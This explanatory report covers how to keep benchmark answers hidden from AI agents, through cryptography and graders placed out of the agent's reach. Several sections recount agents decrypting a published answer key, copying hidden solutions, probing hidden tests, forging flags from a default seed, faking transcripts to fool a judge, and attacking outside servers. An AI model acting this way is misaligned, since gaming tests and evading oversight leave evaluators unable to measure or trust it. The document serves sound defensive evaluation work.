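# Keeping Held-Out Test Answers Secret from Capable AI Agents through Cryptography

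## What has to stay secret, from whom, and the tools for hiding it

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers, companies and governments use to measure what an AI model can do. The score is a valid measure only if the model works out the answers itself, so evaluators withhold some or all of the correct answers. These held-out answers can be single words or numbers, written descriptions of a good response, or test programs that check the code a model submits.

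For years the main worry was contamination through training. Developers train models on text from the web, and a model that saw a test in training can repeat the answers from memory. Many models now work as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a command shell or a browser, and an agent can come across the answers during the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that models may search for benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the testing environment. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring system to score well without doing the intended task. Hiding the answers helps against solution contamination but does not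 fix flaws in the scoring program.

### How a test produces a score

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, divides a benchmark's content into the questions, the answer key, a rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and a procedure for combining the results on single questions into one number. For example, a test might have 1,000 short-answer questions, including "Which metal has the highest melting point?" The evaluator sends this question to the model, which returns text. The grader, a program or a person, compares the text with the held-out answer, "tungsten", and records a 1 if it matches and a 0 if it doesn't. After all 1,000 questions, the grader averages the marks.

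Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, which presents a Microsoft Research India system for testing models on private data, put this into symbols. M is the model's architecture and w its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The questions are x₁ to xₜ, and the correct answers, or labels, are l₁ to lₜ. For each question i:

zᵢ = 1 if M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

Accuracy = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₜ) / t

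A model that matches 640 of the 1,000 labels has an accuracy of 0.64. The calculation uses each label only to check whether it equals the model's output, but whatever does the check must have access to both. *Scorers*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, describes a simple grader that looks for the held-out answer anywhere in the model's output. The institute's published source code for this grader holds the output and the answer in two variables, both in plaintext (readable form).

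Questions are harder to hide than answers because the model has to receive each question to respond to it, but never needs the correct answer.

### Three possible readers

The agent itself is the nearest party from whom the answers must be hidden. Evaluators usually put an agent in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment often built as a container, which is a packaged system with its own files. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) warns that the agent can generally read anything the test's author adds while building the container, so the benchmark it discusses copies in hidden tests only just before they run. Grading often happens in the sandbox too. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), the evaluator of a coding agent may read files the agent produced, run tests against its code or check effects it caused, and in many benchmarks the agent can alter the environment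 where this happens. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) records an agent that found the reference solution and the hidden tests in its container and submitted that solution as its own.

The model's developer may also see the test, and has more time to study it. Most companies offer their strongest models only through an API, which receives questions and returns responses over the internet. Truong and colleagues point out that each call carries the full test input, which the company may log and later train on. The answer key need not be sent, but a developer who has the questions can get answers in other ways. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, some 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. The survey counted access under terms that did not rule out training, so it measures exposure, not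 how much of the material OpenAI used.

Evaluators have mostly relied on promises to address this risk. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, has a private portion that its creators will run only if the operator of the model's API agrees not to keep the items, train on them or inspect them by hand. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts and no-logging policies may not be enough, since private items can accidentally end up in a later training run. The problem disappears when a developer publishes the model's weights, because the evaluator can download the model and test it on a private machine.

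Secrets may also need to be kept from the operator of the machine, often a cloud company from which the evaluator rents computing time. Trask and colleagues write that an untrustworthy operator could look at any data its computers process, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. The operator may also be the developer, as in their trial, where Google supplied both the model and the cloud.

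A protection against one of these readers may do nothing against another, so calling a test set "private" means little unless it is clear who cannot read it. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, copies its rubric (the marking criteria) into the container only after the agent's turn has ended. This stops an agent from finding the rubric while it works, but the machine's operator could still read the file. A no-retention contract binds a company but has no effect on an agent with a shell. Hardware that encrypts its memory keeps the operator out, but programs inside the protected area still handle plaintext, so an agent working there with access to the answer file could open it as easily as on any other computer.

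### What the grader has to do with the answer

The way a grader compares outputs with answers limits the choice of protection. NVIDIA's *Scoring*, a manual page for another testing toolkit, lists text comparison, number extraction, code execution and judgement by a language model. A single benchmark may need more than one of these methods.

Exact matching is the easiest case. The grader removes differences that do not matter, such as capitalization and stray spaces, then checks whether the two strings are identical, without interpreting either one.

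Numeric answers are harder to compare. If a question asks for tungsten's melting point, a sensible grader accepts a value within a few degrees of the reference, so it has to check the size of the difference between the two numbers. Notation causes problems even without a tolerance. UK AISI notes that Inspect's numeric matching does not accept "60%" for a target of 60, because the percentage could also mean 0.6. Inspect has a separate grader for mathematical equivalence, which has to manipulate fractions, roots and sets to decide whether two expressions agree.

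Free-text answers need a judge because a correct answer, such as an explanation of why tungsten has such a high melting point, can be worded in many ways. The judge, a person or a second AI model, compares the answer with a reference answer or rubric. UK AISI shows that Inspect's standard template puts the reference text directly into the judging model's prompt. The model therefore needs the reference in plaintext, and if it runs behind a company's API, that company also receives the held-out answer.

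For programming tasks, the held-out material is often a program. The grader runs hidden tests against the agent's code to see which ones pass, so the secret tests have to execute and interact with code the agent wrote.

### The tools

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice on "advanced cryptography", its term for techniques that go beyond traditional encryption, such as processing data while it stays encrypted. Schneier (2025), in *NCSC Guidance on "Advanced Cryptography"*, highlights its warning to define the problem clearly before choosing a technique. This warning applies well to testing because the tools below differ in which readers they keep out and which comparisons they allow.

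Encryption turns plaintext into data that looks random, and a key, a secret string of digits, turns it back. An evaluator can leave an encrypted file of the 1,000 answers on the test machine as long as the key is somewhere else. But an ordinary grader needs the key during grading. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), a proposal for publishing tests on dangerous subjects without readable answers, compares this to websites that encrypt their users' passwords, where an intruder who reaches the server may also find the key.

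A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. The US standards agency NIST gives the two other properties that matter here in its glossary entry *hash function*. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, or find two different inputs with the same hash. The evaluator can therefore replace the answer "tungsten" with its hash, and the grader can hash the model's output and compare the two, much as a website checks a password without storing it. This works only for exact matches, because a nearly correct answer has a hash that looks nothing like the right one, so the grader cannot measure how close the answer came.

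A salt is extra data that the evaluator adds to an answer before hashing it, and it does not have to be secret. Without one, a person could hash a long list of likely answers once and look for matches across all 1,000 questions. Bricman uses each question as the salt for its own answer, so anyone guessing has to hash their guesses again for each question.

Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box that conceals its contents (hiding) and whose owner cannot change them after handing it over (binding). An evaluator could publish commitments to all 1,000 question-and-answer pairs before the test and later open a random sample for an auditor, who would then know that those pairs had not changed since the commitments were published. Commitments normally mix in fresh random data that the owner keeps secret until the opening. This prevents outsiders from testing guesses against a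 closed commitment, as they could against the hash of a short answer, but it also prevents them from using the commitment to grade answers.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, encrypts the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. The 1,000 answers, the grader and even the model can go inside, where the grader works on plaintext and can therefore make any of the comparisons above. The protection assumes that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer do not collude.

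Attestation lets the evaluator check what software an enclave is running before any answers go in. The chip signs a hash of the loaded software with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and the evaluator compares this hash with that of the program both sides agreed on. A valid signature and a matching hash do not show that the software is harmless, so somebody still has to read the code and make sure that it releases only, say, the total score. Trask and colleagues combine enclaves and attestation for what they call double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the test material and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights.

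Secure multi-party computation (MPC) serves the same purpose without special hardware. Azraoui (2025), in *Advanced privacy-preserving cryptographic techniques*, written for the French data-protection authority, explains it with a puzzle that computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982: two millionaires want to find out which is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. In a test, the developer supplies the model's weights and the evaluator supplies the questions and answers. Their computers exchange messages that look random, and at the end the parties learn that the model got 640 questions right. In measurements by Rajore and colleagues, MPC took roughly 230 to 1,460 times as long per item as ordinary computation.

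Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it. An evaluator could hand over the 1,000 questions and answers in this form and get back an encrypted score. Azraoui reports that the method still takes more computation than MPC, particularly for large calculations. Both methods can in principle perform any comparison that a program can, but judging free text would mean running the whole judging model under the same protection.

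A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. NIST notes that such proofs can also establish that participants in another protocol, such as MPC, behaved correctly. In the running example, an evaluator might prove that 640 of the model's outputs match the answers in the published commitments without opening any of the commitments. Readers could then check the score without seeing the answers. The evaluator still needs the plaintext answers to produce the proof, so the proof does not keep an agent away from the machine that holds them.

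### The comparison has to happen somewhere

None of these tools removes the difficulty that either the answer or a way to check guesses must exist somewhere. Without one of them, the test could not score "tungsten" as right and "osmium" as wrong.

Anyone who holds a file of salted hashes can check guesses the same way the grader does, even though the file contains no readable answers. Bricman concedes that hashing gives no protection at all to the answer to a yes-or-no question, since two attempts settle it, and asks for answers that are obscure yet unambiguous. The risk is greater with a capable model, which may fail a question on its first attempt but still have the right answer among its first hundred. Enclaves, MPC and homomorphic encryption can hide both the answers and the hashes, but they must still output a result. Bricman observes that even a protocol that disclosed only the number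 of correct answers could help someone check individual guesses if they could run it more than once.

How much guessing matters depends largely on who controls the comparison. An evaluator who grades on a separate machine can accept only one set of 1,000 outputs, but anyone with a copy of the published hashes can keep guessing as long as they are willing to pay for the computing.

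## How agents have reached protected answers

In the cases that companies and researchers documented in 2026, agents could usually access the answers or the key to them, so they did not need to make a hundred guesses. In the largest case, agents targeted the grader even though they already had what they needed to score.

### Encrypted answers with a published key

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions about information that is on the web but hard to find. A model needs a search tool to take the test, so the evaluator cannot disconnect it from the internet. The answers are online, encrypted with XOR, an operation that combines each bit of the text with a bit of the key and that anyone with the key can reverse. The key is in the benchmark's public source code. Encryption keeps readable answers off ordinary web pages, where a search tool or a crawler gathering training data might pick them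 up. Publishing the key lets anyone run the test, but it also lets anyone who finds both the encrypted file and the code decrypt the answers.

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found both. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the model had identified the test and decrypted the answers while working on two of the 1,266 problems in a multi-agent setup, where it could hand searches to sub-agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* summarizes Anthropic's account. One run began as an ordinary search and used some 30 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) across dozens of sites and twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, the model began to consider whether such an oddly specific question might have come from an exam. It considered several known benchmarks before identifying BrowseComp, and it obtained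 the answers to all 1,266 questions in plaintext. It checked its answer to one of the two problems with a normal web search and submitted the other directly.

The same strategy failed on 16 other problems. The Decoder attributes these failures to technical obstacles, such as a file format the model's tools could not read or a site that required a login. These obstacles did more to protect the answers than the encryption did. In four cases, the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable response.

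The effect on the score was small. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an improved detection process flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in an unintended way in the multi-agent run, including the two decryptions. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those problems. The model still got 8 of them right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best single-agent run, Anthropic marked three flagged solutions wrong without rerunning them, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Marking all 11 multi-agent solutions wrong in the same way would have lowered the multi-agent score to about 85.9%.

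Anthropic does not regard the model's behavior as a security problem, because nobody had told it to restrict its search. But the company wants researchers to treat the integrity of tests as a continuing contest with an adversary, not something they can settle once when they design a benchmark. Although the correction was small, it supports that view, because a successful decryption exposed the whole answer key even though each run had only one question to answer.

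### Answers left in the workspace

SWE-bench Pro tests whether agents can make changes to real software. Its tasks come from changes that developers have already made to public projects, so every task has the developers' own code as a reference solution and hidden tests that check the agent's version.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* records that Claude Opus 4.8 copied the solution to one of these tasks, which was to repair how Ansible, a program for managing many computers at once, handles remote connections. The agent found the reference solution and the hidden tests in its container, ran the tests, checked that its files matched the solution exactly, and received credit for the repair. In a second SWE-bench Pro task, the agent found the developers' fix in the project's public history, which the task's own label pointed to. Removing files from the container would not have stopped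 the agent from finding that fix.

These two runs came from an audit of 2,385 agent runs on 15 benchmarks. The auditors had a language model examine the record of each run and decide whether the test had exposed a shortcut, whether the agent had used it, and whether the score had risen as a result. An agent that opened a hidden file but made no use of it therefore did not count. Where they had a fair comparison, the auditors measured the inflation as

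G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In Frontier Science, a set of research problems, many agents found the papers from which the problems came and copied the solutions. Runs that closely matched a source paper scored 0.850 on average and the others 0.403, a gap of 0.447. The audit has no such comparison for the Ansible task, so it leaves open whether the agent could have made the repair unaided.

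The audit is a poor guide to how common such cases are in SWE-bench Pro. It found a problem in 14 of 130 runs, but the auditors had picked those runs because they looked suspicious.

### What hidden tests did to one measurement

Access to hidden material can distort a result far more than it did in BrowseComp. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model built intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests, rather than gradually inferring the tests from its scores. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

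METR reports its results as a time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with the runs in which it had detected cheating:

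| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | beyond 270 hours | none given |

The first method, METR's standard one, probably understates the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. The second, leaving the attempts out, removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Under the third, the model gets credit for work it did not do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded, partly from other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

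Not all of the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours comes from leaked tests. METR counts as cheating any use of a bug in the test environment or of a strategy the task forbids, and it does not say how many of the attempts involved hidden answers. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Three of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions barely affect its average score, but a time horizon at the top of the range depends on a few long tasks, so a few compromised runs can leave the evaluator without a usable number.

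### When the grader is the target

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests hacking ability with 898 tasks based on real software flaws. The agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. Each target machine contains a flag, a secret string that an agent should be able to read only by breaking in. Submitting the flag proves that the agent got in. The researchers do not have a working attack for every task, so there is no complete answer key to steal.

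A flag does not show how the agent got in, so the published design adds a second check. An AI judge reads a transcript of the agent's actions and decides whether the agent used the flaw it was given. In the researchers' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. About 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages through a server that supplied their software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the safety organization Redwood Research, reconstructs what these agents did from some 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

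Within hours the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags. It used an HMAC, a hash that nobody can predict without knowing a secret value. But the secret, called the seed, was still set to its default, which the agents described in their messages as public. One agent captured a real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. The agents could then produce the right flag for any of their tasks without breaking into anything.

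They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented this judge, yet many agents tried to deceive or disable it. METR sorts these attempts into three groups: replacing the target with one that was easier to attack, falsifying the transcript, and tampering with the grading itself. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the grader worked.

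METR concludes that the agents in this attack mainly wanted to understand the grader and were less interested in stealing answer keys, while OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. In support of OpenAI's account, the agents took private benchmark files, including a 731 MB file from CyberGym, a similar test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. But many of the agents had already concluded that their own task was impossible, which would mean there was no solution to steal. This fits OpenAI's figures, in which the 198 of 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. METR's reading seems better supported, but the investigators had six days and left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which made mistakes that they did not always catch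 quickly.

A secret seed would have kept the agents from calculating the flags, but it would not have protected the target machines, the transcripts or the grading program. An agent that controls any of these may be able to pass without knowing the secret. Adding a judge does not fully solve the problem, because the judge needs an accurate transcript. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of a command, all apparently small trials of the technique. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the fake output METR found in transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

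Neither organization has published a corrected score for these runs. METR did not look closely at the agents' final submissions, and many of the runs ended abruptly on July 12. METR saw no sign that the agents had found a general way around the grader by July 13, the end of the period it investigated.

OpenAI traces some of the behavior to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not read. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup to get the hidden original, copied it exactly and received a reward. That reward made the model more likely to try such things again, whereas the same leak in a test would have spoiled only one result.

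### Whether any encryption was broken

None of the published accounts describes an agent defeating a sound cipher. Claude Opus 4.6 used the correct key and did not exploit any weakness in the XOR encryption, which can be very weak depending on how its user chooses the key. Even the strongest cipher available would have failed in the same way with its key in the same place. The ExploitGym agents had the seed, so they did not need to break the HMAC.

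In the wider attack, agents forged credentials that should have been impossible to forge, but they did so without breaking the signature scheme. OpenAI attributes the first forgery to faulty software, which let the package server accept a credential with an invalid digital signature and issue a valid one in return. The agents later obtained the server's signing key and could make their own credentials.

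The accounts of the SWE-bench Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol cases do not mention encryption. In the Ansible task, the files were readable.

The failures therefore resulted from problems with keys, placement and access, along with ordinary software flaws. These cases don't show whether agents can break ciphers, because the agents had an easier route every time. No case tested a capable agent against sound encryption with a key it could not reach. The record also includes only what somebody noticed. Anthropic found three of the unintended solutions in its single-agent BrowseComp run only after improving its detection, and the judge in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* missed 9 of 38 cases of copying that people had identified by hand.

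An evaluator can correct some of these mistakes by replacing a default seed or keeping a key out of public code. Hidden tests are harder to protect, because GPT-5.6 Sol learned about them through the work it submitted for grading.

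## Moving the grading out of the agent's reach

The simplest way to protect an answer key, which needs no cryptography, is to keep it in plaintext on a machine the agent cannot enter and grade the agent's work there after it has finished. Because the grader can read everything, it can make any kind of comparison. Hashing limits which comparisons are possible, and enclaves and encrypted computation add overhead, so an evaluator needs a reason to prefer any of these methods.

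Programming contests have long had to grade code they cannot trust. *Who Grades the Agent?* cites a 2021 survey of contest graders by Mareš, who recommends separating the trusted parts of the grader from the submissions and connecting the two through a narrow interface. Agents make this harder because they leave behind an altered system rather than a single program, and the alterations may include the tools and files that the tests depend on.

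In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) call for "separate privilege domains for the agent and the answers", meaning that nothing the agent is allowed to do should give it access to the answers. They distinguish inner protections, which come from training a model to behave well, from outer protections, which are built into the test environment. In their view, current security benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. This is a poor way to protect a test of hacking ability, because cheating takes the same skill that the test measures.

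### How SplitBench grades a task

*Who Grades the Agent?* presents SplitBench, a system for grading coding agents that applies this separation. Moving the answer file is not enough for coding tasks, because the grader has to run the agent's code, and any expected answers in the tests end up in the same place as that code. SplitBench therefore runs the code in one place and judges the results in another.

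One of its tasks concerns ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to extend the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, so that users can take every second or third character of a text. The expression "abcdef"[::2] should start at the first character and move two places at a time, which gives a, c and e, or "ace". In DeepSWE, the benchmark from which the task comes, a single test file contains the expression, the expected "ace" and the code that compares them, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench separates these parts:

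1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can try out expressions there, but these trials don't count.
2. The agent's environment stops. SplitBench captures the files that the agent changed, but only in the directories meant for its work. Altered test files and running programs stay behind.
3. SplitBench copies the changes onto a clean copy of the original system and builds the modified interpreter.
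4. In a fresh environment with no network access, a small program called an adapter receives the test inputs, including "abcdef"[::2], and runs the interpreter on them.
5. The adapter returns whatever the interpreter produced, such as "ace", without checking it.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right format and is not too large.
7. The grader, which the paper calls the Oracle, compares the returned value with the "ace" in its own file and decides whether the attempt passes.

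The full task has 109 inputs in four groups. Each group runs in a fresh environment, and the agent passes only if all four groups pass.

SplitBench assumes that the agent's code has taken over the environment in step 4. The code could replace the adapter and send back anything, but a message that all tests had passed would not work because the grader expects values. To forge the right value, the code would have to produce "ace" for an input it had not seen before, which amounts to solving the task if the tests are thorough. The code receives the test inputs but cannot pass them on, since SplitBench destroys the environment afterwards. The agent also gets no score back, so it cannot learn about the hidden tests from intermediate submissions the way GPT-5.6 Sol did.

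Some tasks don't require the grader to run anything. In chess-best-move, from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The grader compares the moves in the file with its own list.

Only the hidden test data and a random seed have to stay secret in SplitBench. Everything else, including the comparison code, can be public. The seed determines the inputs for randomized tests, and the operator must choose a new seed for each run. The ExploitGym agents could calculate flags because OpenAI had left a seed at its default value.

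The separation is incomplete for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. DeepSWE tasks often include these tests, sometimes thousands of them. In 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench accepts the regression test results as reported, so an agent's code could forge them. The code would still have to return correct values for the new feature.

### What the conversion cost

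The researchers tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 and succeeded with 180. AI agents did most of the work. For each task, one agent rewrote the grading and a second agent looked for ways to break it, until the second agent was satisfied. The median task took just under two hours and cost about $10 at public prices, and the total cost was about $3,000. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the work and later revisions made because the researchers changed their rules.

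The reviewers found problems in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67 of them. Moving a benchmark to a separate grader without such a review would probably introduce new security holes.

SplitBench's design caused 14 of the 22 failures. It carries files from one environment to the next, so it cannot grade a task whose result is a running server. It also excludes tasks that set a speed target or need special system privileges. The other eight failures had causes such as a reference solution that failed its own tests.

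To check whether converting the tasks changed how they were graded, the researchers had two agents, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, attempt them under both systems. They then ran each attempt's files through the other system's grader. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which SplitBench ignores. The last involved a program whose behavior depended on timing. The comparison excludes seven attempts that SplitBench wrongly refused to grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower agreement to 98.2%.

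The separation hardly slowed the agents. The Claude agent's median attempt took 157 seconds under SplitBench and 152 under the original system, and the GPT agent's took 280 and 279.

### What attackers got past

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them. It made two attempts at each task, one knowing only how SplitBench works in general and one with the task's grading code as well. It never received the files of expected answers. Anthropic's safeguards against misuse stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, which left 307. SplitBench rejected 243 of these, and 64 passed:

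| Why the attempt passed | General knowledge only | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own tests were too weak | 14 | 33 |
| The attacker used answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| The attacker faked the implementation | 0 | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 1 | 1 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 | 0 |
| **Passed, out of attempts completed** | **22 of 139** | **42 of 168** |

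About one attempt in five succeeded, but most of these successes exploited weak tests and did not depend on where the answers were. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset, and the test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. An attacker passed by listing every number below ten million. The original grader also accepted 40 of the 47 attempts that exploited weak tests. A task's author has to fix such tests, wherever the grader runs.

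In the three faked implementations, the agent's code returned correct values without implementing what the task required, and the grader checked only the values. For example, one task was to add certain statistics to a software library, and the agent's code passed the calculations to another library that already included them.

Only one of the 64 passes relied on a hidden answer that had leaked from the grading side. In the converted version of chess-best-move, a comment in the grading code stated the expected move, and the attacker that had the code read it there. An attacker without the code could not have seen the comment. SplitBench's rules require every expected answer to be in a separate data file, but the agent that wrote the conversion broke this rule and the agent that reviewed it did not notice. The researchers think a careful human reader would have caught the mistake, and they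 recommend a human review for anyone who does not run a full round of attacks.

The attack campaign found no flaw in SplitBench, but that is weaker evidence of security than it looks. The instructions barred the attacker from trying to escape its container or attack the underlying machine, because the model's safeguards otherwise intervened. The campaign therefore tested only the path from the agent's files to the verdict.

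During the conversions, the agents wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which shows how often tests that run beside an agent's code can be fooled. SplitBench accepted none, but that was guaranteed, because the researchers approved a conversion only after it rejected all of its attacks.

### Where other frameworks put the grader

Most evaluators use an existing framework, and these differ in how much they separate grading from the agent. In Inspect, the grading code runs outside the sandbox, which UK AISI calls a distinguishing feature. CAISI, METR and the evaluation group Apollo Research have adopted AISI's sandboxing tools. According to the *Sandboxing* page of AISI's manual, the only part of grading that runs inside the sandbox is the commands the grading code sends there. This is enough for a question with the answer "tungsten", because the answer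 never has to enter the sandbox. For a programming task, the grader typically sends its tests into the sandbox where the agent worked, and they run among whatever the agent left behind. NVIDIA says its own toolkit also runs the tests for agent benchmarks in the sandbox the agent has modified.

Harbor (2026), the framework behind both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, added a separate sandbox for testing in May. Its documentation page *environment variables* now labels this option the default. Harbor copies only the files that a task names into the second sandbox. It describes the change as an additional security boundary but notes that the tests can no longer inspect running programs. SplitBench lost some of its tasks because of the same restriction.

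*Who Grades the Agent?* compares several frameworks, and the main differences are these:

| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | What determines the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the agent's sandbox | A grader outside, using results from the sandbox |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Grading code in that container, under a different user account |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent's machine | Tests on that machine |
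| SWE-bench | A fresh container | A test log that the agent's code can write to |
| Harbor, shared sandbox | The agent's container | Tests in that container |
| Harbor, separate sandbox | A fresh container | Tests in that container |
| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each group of tests | A grader outside, using returned values |

A fresh container removes anything the agent left running, but the agent's code then runs in the new container alongside the tests. *Who Grades the Agent?* cites work by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the tests into a clean container and repeatedly strengthened them. Their strongest attacker, which could read the tests, still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with SplitBench's results because the tasks and attackers differed, but it shows that a second container may not be enough if the verdict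 still comes from inside it.

Separate user accounts are another partial measure. The METR Task Standard uses them, and so does the Rewardkit Worker, a tool that Harbor's developers proposed in October 2026. The Worker runs the agent's code under an account without permission to open the answer files, which are in the same container. UK AISI warns Inspect users not to rely on restricted accounts to contain an adversarial model, since a capable one may gain full control of its container. As a stronger option, METR lets task authors put secret material on a second virtual machine that the agent cannot log into unless the task allows it.

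### What official guidance asks for

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators stop agents from editing files used in scoring, add checks the agent does not know about, and remove anything from the environment that reveals the solution. CAISI now runs its own coding evaluations entirely offline, but in cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit sites on an approved list. The recommendations do not include running the grader on a separate machine.

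CAISI also uses AI models to review records of what agents did, and these reviewers spotted shortcuts more reliably once they had the intended solutions. An evaluator who locks the answers away with the grader therefore needs to decide how to give the reviewers access. CAISI suggests that benchmark authors could share solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data and away from agents.

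The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to consider keeping questions, answers or both private, but its guidance excludes tests of agents. The guidance refers readers to other documents for advice on configuring sandboxes, including the US document NIST AI 800-2. CAISI announced this set of voluntary practices as a draft for public comment in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

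### What a separate grader leaves exposed

The answers still exist in plaintext, so whoever controls the grading machine can read them, copy them or leave them in the wrong place, as happened with the comment in chess-best-move. This may not matter to an evaluator who owns the machine and trusts the staff, but one who rents it from a cloud company has to trust that company too, or use something like an enclave.

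The protection also lasts only as long as the isolation holds. SplitBench runs in Docker containers, which all share the core of the host machine's operating system. *Who Grades the Agent?* acknowledges that a flaw in that core, such as the one agents exploited in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, would defeat every boundary SplitBench sets up. Virtual machines separate programs more strongly, and SplitBench could use them without changing its design, but researchers have found flaws in them too. UK AISI points out that Inspect does not check whether Docker has the latest security updates, so the evaluator has to check.

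Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical benchmark that keeps its answers on the host machine, outside the agent's container. One misconfigured connection between the host and the container would let the agent collect the answers to every task. They conclude that the test environment must be more secure than the software the agent is supposed to attack, which is hard to achieve if that software is a well-reviewed cryptographic library.

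Abdelnabi and colleagues propose two ways to check whether the barrier is holding. The first is to plant canaries, which are random values placed where an honest agent has no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's output, the agent has looked where it should not have, and its score is void. Canaries cannot reveal an agent that reads an answer but leaves the canary out of its output, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the barrier held. The second is to give an agent a budget of, say, $10,000 to break into the test environment, and to treat the environment as secure enough if the agent fails. Abdelnabi and colleagues say this is no guarantee. The test would also need to be repeated as models improve.

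Moving the grader does not protect answers that are already public. Both benchmarks converted for SplitBench are public, along with their tests, and 12 of the 64 successful attacks relied on answers the attacker remembered or found online. Blocking internet access helps against searching, but an agent can still use answers it remembers. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and that their performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks. To protect against memorized answers, an evaluator has to write new test inputs and keep them unpublished.

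A separate grader also places no obligation on the model's developer. SplitBench keeps the hidden inputs and expected answers in environments that have no connection to the model. But as in any test run through an API, the company that runs the model still receives the task description and can follow the agent's work.

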